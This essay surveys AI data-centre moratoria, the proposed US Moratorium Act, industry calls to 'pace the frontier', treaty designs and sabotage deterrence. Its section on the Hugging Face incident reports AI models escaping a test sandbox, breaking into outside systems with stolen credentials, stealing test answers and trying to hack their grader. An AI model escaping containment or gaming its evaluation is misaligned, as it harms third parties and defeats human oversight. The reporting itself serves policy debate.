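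A foreign government could keep building data centres and still get hardware covered by the bill's export ban if it had comparable rules on product approval, workers and the environment. The bill does not explain how the Commerce Department should judge whether foreign rules are comparable. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as the way to stop a global race.

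### Support in Congress

Neither version of the bill has got past its first committee. The Senate sent S. 4214 to its Commerce Committee on 25 March, and Sanders still had no cosponsors in late April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. It is still before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026).

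The most important convert so far is Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on that committee, who endorsed a national moratorium in June. In an interview with Siegel a month later, he seemed to want to use it mainly as a threat. He wants to try federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs first, and to turn to a moratorium if those fail. The party's leaders had not gone even that far. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, pointed out that they had never said "Don't build data centers".

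On 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats called on Congress to pass the bill. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee; Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department; and two incoming members, Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence. Pingree complained about energy costs, the grid, pollution and health. The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the event, and its petition, *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, also focuses on electricity, water and the climate.

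The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Even if it passed, President Trump, whose administration strongly supports data centres, would almost certainly veto it. The November call matters more as a sign of what Democrats might do after 2028, but most of the party's likely presidential candidates are still cautious. Axios asked nearly 20 of them, and only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna expressed any support for a data-centre pause (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios, 2026).

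### State and local moratoria

Cities, counties and states have moved much faster than Congress. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria in March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the number above 300 in October. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Eight more places approved moratoria in a single week in September, according to Gen Urbano's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026).

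The rules vary a good deal in size and length. These are some of the more important or unusual ones, all from 2026.

| Place | Measure | Sites covered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill, vetoed in April | Above 20 MW | Until November 2027 |
| New York | Governor's order, July | 50 MW or more | Until a study is finished, about a year |
| New York | Bill, passed in June but not yet signed | 20 MW or more | One year |
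| Texas | Governor's directive, August | Those awaiting a grid connection | Until an audit is finished |
| Hill County, Texas | County moratorium, May | All new sites | One year |
| Sarasota County, Florida | County moratorium | 50 MW or more | At least until July 2027 |
| Minneapolis | City moratorium | Above 350,000 square feet | Six months |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | County ban, September | All new sites | Permanent |

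Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April, and its supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills), she said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided 22% of the town's tax base, and the project promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Places that badly need work may welcome data centres that other places want to keep out, so a statewide rule will go against the wishes of some of them.

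New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026), but Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order on 14 July. The order pauses state environmental permits while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. It has no fixed deadline and exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). On 2 December some lawmakers were still urging Hochul to sign the stricter bill (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

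Texas is a more surprising case because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted the state to data-centre companies. In August he told regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid before approving any more, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). TechSpot reports that projects that bring their own power are exempt. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid, but a company can still train the same model with its own gas turbines, so the pause does nothing about AI safety.

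Other states may follow. Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, and a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium (DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* covers the first and links to the second). Memphis, home of the Colossus 2 data centre, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium, according to BDC Network's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

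Voters have been even keener on limits than officials, favouring them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans and 12 partial ones among the results. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) differs slightly, counting five outright bans in Ohio alone, where Bonatesta counts three. Four other Ohio towns banned sites above 25 MW. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. The ballot contests were about local construction, though, so they are weak evidence of whether people would support a halt to AI.

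### Why act before anyone else

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, called a national moratorium "idiocy" because it would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Town councils hear a similar objection, that the company will build in the next county instead. This hardly matters to residents concerned about water and noise, since they still get what they wanted. But moving construction elsewhere doesn't address concerns about AI itself, so supporters with those concerns usually argue that acting first sets an example, creates bargaining power and delays developers.

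The idea of a moratorium has spread within the United States, perhaps by example. Sanders was the first member of Congress to support one, in late 2025, when most Democrats who were asked about it rejected it. By August 2026 candidates from both parties were calling for state pauses. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that supporters of AI worried that New York's order would encourage other states. But places with rising electricity bills might have passed moratoria without an example to follow. There is also little sign yet that an American moratorium would persuade a foreign government, and China, the most important one to persuade, does not face the same voters or electricity prices.

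Sanders's answer on China is to cooperate. In April he brought American and Chinese researchers together at the Capitol and called for dialogue between the two countries, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. On this view, the United States can hardly ask China to slow down while building as fast as it can itself. The Moratorium Act's findings quote two company heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said they would support slowing down if others did too. Their condition supports an international agreement, but the bill would have the United States act before one exists.

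Bargaining power is easiest to see at home, where companies that want permits have a reason to accept rules on electricity and water. Pallone's staff have already met Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others to discuss their projects. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that local governments increasingly use a pause to write rules before any developer applies.

The bill's bargaining power abroad would come from its export ban. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so many countries would have a strong reason to pass comparable laws. But existing controls already bar Chinese buyers from the best chips, so the ban would take much less from China than from Britain or the Gulf states. An offer to restore sales might interest China more, but the laws required in return do not include a halt. The conditions for ending the American moratorium also do not mention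 foreign restraint, so it would continue whether China agreed to stop training frontier models or sped up. A version meant for bargaining would need to make the moratorium depend on what other countries do.

The bill's export ban, a tool no county has, addresses the objection that companies will build abroad. It covers sales to anyone in a country without comparable laws, including the foreign branches of American companies, so Microsoft could not simply cancel an American site and ship the same chips to Malaysia. Smugglers and foreign chipmakers would have strong incentives to get round the ban, but if it worked in practice, a federal stop would be much harder to avoid than a local one.

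The evidence on how much moratoria delay construction is mixed. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the Texas pause put 49.8 gigawatts of projects at risk of delay, about a fifth of the American total in planning. It estimated that the lost revenue could reach $8 billion by early 2027, according to Utility Dive. Many of those projects would probably never have been built anyway, which the audit may help to establish. Elsewhere, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project planned in areas with moratoria and found that only three, with 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned there, were likely to be delayed, Tom's Hardware reports. The rest were unaffected because the moratorium didn't apply to their site, permit or construction schedule. Developers expect to open 38 gigawatts in 2027, so local moratoria have barely slowed them so far.

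A federal stop would do far more. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and if American capacity would otherwise grow at that rate, a year-long stop would leave American developers with about 40% of the capacity they would have had. They would keep their existing chips and go on improving their methods. Rahm Emanuel, a possible Democratic presidential candidate, told Axios that "A pause is fine — but then what?" He was talking about energy, but the question is harder to answer when the concern is safety, because a country worried about superintelligence would need to use the year to get other countries to stop too, whereas a town can use it to write rules on water and noise.

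## The case for building a brake and slowing down together

Many people at the leading AI companies want to be able to slow down frontier model development, but not to stop it. They argue that safety research takes time, and that no company or country will fall behind its rivals to allow for it. Governments should therefore prepare a way for everyone to slow down together, and use it only as much as safety work requires.

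### The companies' change of mind

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, writes that in January 2026 Amodei already called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. In June Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The company's Claude models were already writing most of its new code, and Anthropic concluded that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing recursive self-improvement.

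That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. OpenAI had said that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide how fast AI advances.

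On 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown.

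The signers wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction. Nor did they propose a treaty, a limit on compute or a test for when to use the tools. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the statement, thinks its vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let people who disagree about the danger sign the same text.

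The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Musk's company was the only notable absence.

An early count found 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, based on headcounts from LinkedIn. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134 in a copy of the list saved on the first day. By early August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The number of senior names is impressive for companies that compete this hard. But it is easy to ask for tools that nobody has to use yet, so the signatures are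 weak evidence that these people would accept a real slowdown.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test in a closed environment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research prototype. The models broke out, reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's live systems and steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype.

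This incident was one of two reasons Amodei (2026) wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown. He described the agents as a collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

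His forecast is a personal guess, and one break-in cannot show how fast models will improve. The break-in is better evidence that a leading developer failed to contain its own models and was slow to notice, which is a more ordinary problem.

Amodei's other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building new AI. If this continues, safety researchers will have less and less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

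### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

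Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access to each frontier company, much like that of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The later steps depend on this one, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had committed to this step on its own, and the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. A White House accord has encouraged similar access across the industry.

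The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. They would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping export controls on chips. Amodei does not think the steps have to come strictly in this order.

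In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

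Amodei estimates that America's lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. If only democracies slow down, they can therefore gain about a year at most, and probably less, before China catches up. To gain two years, they would need China to slow down too, or export controls to hold it back.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years is far too short. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*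 makes a related objection, that risks on the scale Amodei describes need rules that reach beyond one group of countries. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an authority that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's November essay turned the plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

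- Developers must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers must test models, and can block both their release and further training inside the company.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a developer must wait before using it to improve the next one.
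- Above certain levels of capability, a developer cannot train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Under the last principle, a company that could not show enough progress on safety would have to stop. Amodei's plan is therefore closer to a halt than he makes it sound, though how close depends on where the law sets the levels and who judges the evidence.

The waiting period, the most novel of the five, would give people perhaps 60 to 90 days to study each new model before it helps to make the next, and a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei sees no need to forbid routine uses of models, such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have long relied on. But he considers it dangerous for models to build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, and he thinks this may be possible in the near future.

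Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how little time this could add. Suppose that AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and that capability research stops completely during each wait. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei hopes for. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers would keep using the previous model while they waited. Häggström also thinks that six generations may be a gross overestimate.

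The law would also need to separate capabilities research from safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own wait. The two overlap a good deal, so inspectors would have to make difficult judgements about individual projects. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

Anthropic has also made larger sacrifices. It postponed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.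 Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them at any time.

### Treaties with a trigger

Some treaty designs also leave developers fairly free until something triggers oversight or a stop. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and proposed their own treaty. Like the MIRI draft, it has a compute threshold, but crossing it brings strict oversight rather than an automatic ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

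Other designs use signs of danger as the trigger. Wagman has proposed an approach based on warning signs that countries share. In an earlier scheme for companies, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer pauses when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. It notifies the other developers, who pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The experts may still disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous, which is the harder question for a treaty.

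A developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it, which is an advantage of a compute threshold. But the size of a run is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Warning signs indicate danger more directly, but they appear only once a model exists. Somebody also has to notice and report them, and in the Hugging Face case the victim was the first to notice.

A company or government that wants to carry on could also call an incident minor, or avoid running the tests that might reveal a problem. A treaty based on warning signs would therefore need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators in every country with frontier developers, including China. A treaty would probably work best with both triggers, using a compute threshold to determine whom to inspect and warning signs to determine when to stop.

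Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with. A trigger might be easier for them to accept than an immediate halt, because neither would have to give anything up until both had seen evidence of danger. It would also leave them with huge stocks of chips and very capable models when it was time to stop.

### Slowing down alone

The usual argument against slowing down alone is that a company that does so loses to less careful rivals. Critics reply that people should not help to build something that might kill everyone, whatever their competitors do. In the autumn this became a debate about "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposed SURA, although he supports a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that anyone building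 something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a more practical plan. One company announces that it has stopped capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the others do not follow, it resumes. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. Irving also doubts that getting a company to promise to pause when others do is easier than getting it to pause alone. To keep that promise, the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

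A pause with a time limit is a good answer to the claim that slowing down alone is always too damaging for a company, because the company loses only a limited part of its lead. Anthropic is already delaying a model by six weeks. Investors evidently did not panic, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan, though six weeks is short and share prices move for many reasons.

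But if one company pauses and nobody follows, the benefit is small. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so another would soon take the lead. A company that pauses alone does so mainly to persuade others to pause, and nobody has yet paused long enough to show whether this works.

### Companies writing their own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not trust the industry to police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison with banks, because bank supervisors get results only when the government can impose serious penalties, and an evaluator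 invited in by a company has no such power.

The second step invites more suspicion, because companies that agree to slow down together might also keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn added to the suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

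Amodei's November principles answer some of these objections. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed testers could block a model, and Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules. The legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI safety also wrote in a September letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But Congress has not passed any of Amodei's principles, so for now Anthropic is largely following rules it chose for itself.

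### Braking too late

A more basic objection from supporters of a halt is that companies will keep building more dangerous models while everyone prepares to slow down. Nate Soares of MIRI called the July statement decent by the standards of 2024, but still too soft. He thinks security measures and stronger oversight will be useless once AI systems are seriously improving themselves. He also thought the statement's opening line, about a better future that is not guaranteed, played down the danger. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about its safety, and that its engineers would look bad if they began by promising better commutes.

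In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin argues that this amounts to racing to win. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is following such a plan and may have less than a month's lead left when it needs it. Amodei says he aims to show that careful practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He denies that his aim is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

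The record of earlier promises to pause is not encouraging. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls, and several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face incident may have reached that level. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Altman has said that the company partially halted work to deal with its alignment problems. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has kept such a promise when the company itself judges whether it has reached the risk level.

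The best reply is that governments need most of the same tools for a halt as for a slowdown. They cannot enforce either without knowing where the chips are, what companies are training and whether a rival is cheating. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about international restraint but allows that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. If that happens, governments that have already built these tools could act much faster. This is a strong argument for building them now, but it gives no reason to keep training larger models in the meantime.

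## The case against a treaty

The Trump administration wants the United States to build the most powerful AI first, rather than halt or join a shared slowdown, and it trusts American companies to keep that AI safe without binding rules. Other opponents of a treaty worry more about the dangers but would rather rely on a technological lead, or on the threat of sabotage, than trust China to keep an agreement. Some people think the dangers are exaggerated.

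### Keeping the lead

In his foreword to the White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), Trump called it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, signed the introduction with two other officials.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most detailed argument for staying ahead of China. Published that May, four months before Amodei called for pacing, it contrasts two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI has spread around the world.

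Anthropic's main fear is repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI might do that work instead. Anthropic also expects armies to start using new AI capabilities within weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. On this view, if a country stops while its rival carries on, the rival will have the next such model and could use it against the country that stopped.

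Anthropic argues that when Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models without proper safety testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also says Chinese developers have been less careful. In 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but a US government body ran that test.

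China's weakness is its lack of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It says Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries, and training their models on the outputs of American models (distillation).

If frontier training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, an elevenfold gap in compute amounts to a lead of roughly a year and a half, which is in the middle of Anthropic's range. This rough estimate assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest runs and that Chinese developers stop learning from American models.

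Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. They think the treaty is worth that loss because being ahead does not make ASI controllable. This is a good reply to anyone who expects alignment to be very hard, but it will not persuade people who think careful companies can align ASI.

The lead would probably also do less for safety than Anthropic suggests. The top American companies are only a few months apart, so they would still feel pressure to release models early even if China were two years behind. They would need to agree to use some of the lead for safety, which Amodei later proposed in September. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. A large American lead may make China more willing to talk, but a two-year lead would also give the United States more to lose by agreeing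 to stop.

### Domestic and voluntary rules

A country that races ahead still has to keep its own models safe, and the Trump administration mostly leaves this to the companies. On 29 September 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had got into outside systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just made "super intelligence" the government's official name for all AI, so the accord covers today's frontier models, not just ASI.

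Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic and Musk for xAI, alongside Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed to four layers of controls, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

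- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any cyber, biological or chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators.

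The companies will also meet regularly to update their safety standards. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but gave no date.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) notes that it contains no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

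The administration has supported voluntary measures elsewhere. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, 17 months after he revoked President Biden's order on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The declaration from an international AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", an emphasis MeriTalk described as in line with the administration's positions.

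There is a reasonable case for a domestic accord instead of a treaty. Companies know their own models better than any inspector does, and they can change their controls within weeks, while a treaty might take years to negotiate. A domestic accord also doesn't depend on China keeping its word. Companies have a commercial reason to control their models, since customers will not want ones that break into other people's systems. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg has opposed a coordinated slowdown and that some technology leaders resent the idea that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own.

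Supporters of a halt think the accord omits the most important measures. It does not limit compute or capabilities, and it never requires a company to stop. Its signatories promise to find and fix problems, which works only if people are still able to fix things after a mistake. It also doesn't apply to Chinese developers. Because the accord carries no penalty, it does little to change each company's expectation that it would lose by slowing down alone.

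The accord also relies on executives listening to their staff. Basu notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. The leaders might also have dismissed warnings from another internal team, though a board committee that heard the warnings directly might have acted on them.

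### Deterrence by sabotage

Voluntary rules at home also do little to reassure a rival government that fears being left behind. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) notes that the US monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. The arms race that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

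In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using this fear to keep the peace. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument for critics. A country with sole control of ASI could develop new weapons far faster than anyone else, and might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use ASI peacefully, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. If every country expects this, none will try to take sole control of ASI.

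The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a country acts before its rival's project succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. The country does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

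Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are believable because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems, perhaps thousands of them, do all the work of building their successors. States could start making these threats without signing a treaty.

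Critics doubt that states would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country could approach ASI in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Anthropic's models already write most of its new code, for example, and it is hard to say how much more of the work they would have to do before a rival should attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that countries cannot easily observe each other's progress. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the plan circular, because countries would need inspections to know when to carry out their threats, but are supposed to use those threats to obtain inspections.

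Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no country seems willing to test the threshold. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while a company can automate its research in private. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice. If it took only weeks, as some of their critics think possible, rivals would probably notice too late to stop it.

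Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games that the essay's author has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

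A country might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to make its threat frightening enough, which brings it closer to war. Even a cyberattack could be risky, because in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to protect their projects too heavily, but weak security would help thieves as well as saboteurs.

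In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each claim in the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Each probability in the table is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has ASI | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
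| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI by six months or more. The estimates are personal judgements, and small changes to them matter. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Even a 39% chance is not much to rely on if the aim is to prevent ASI altogether.

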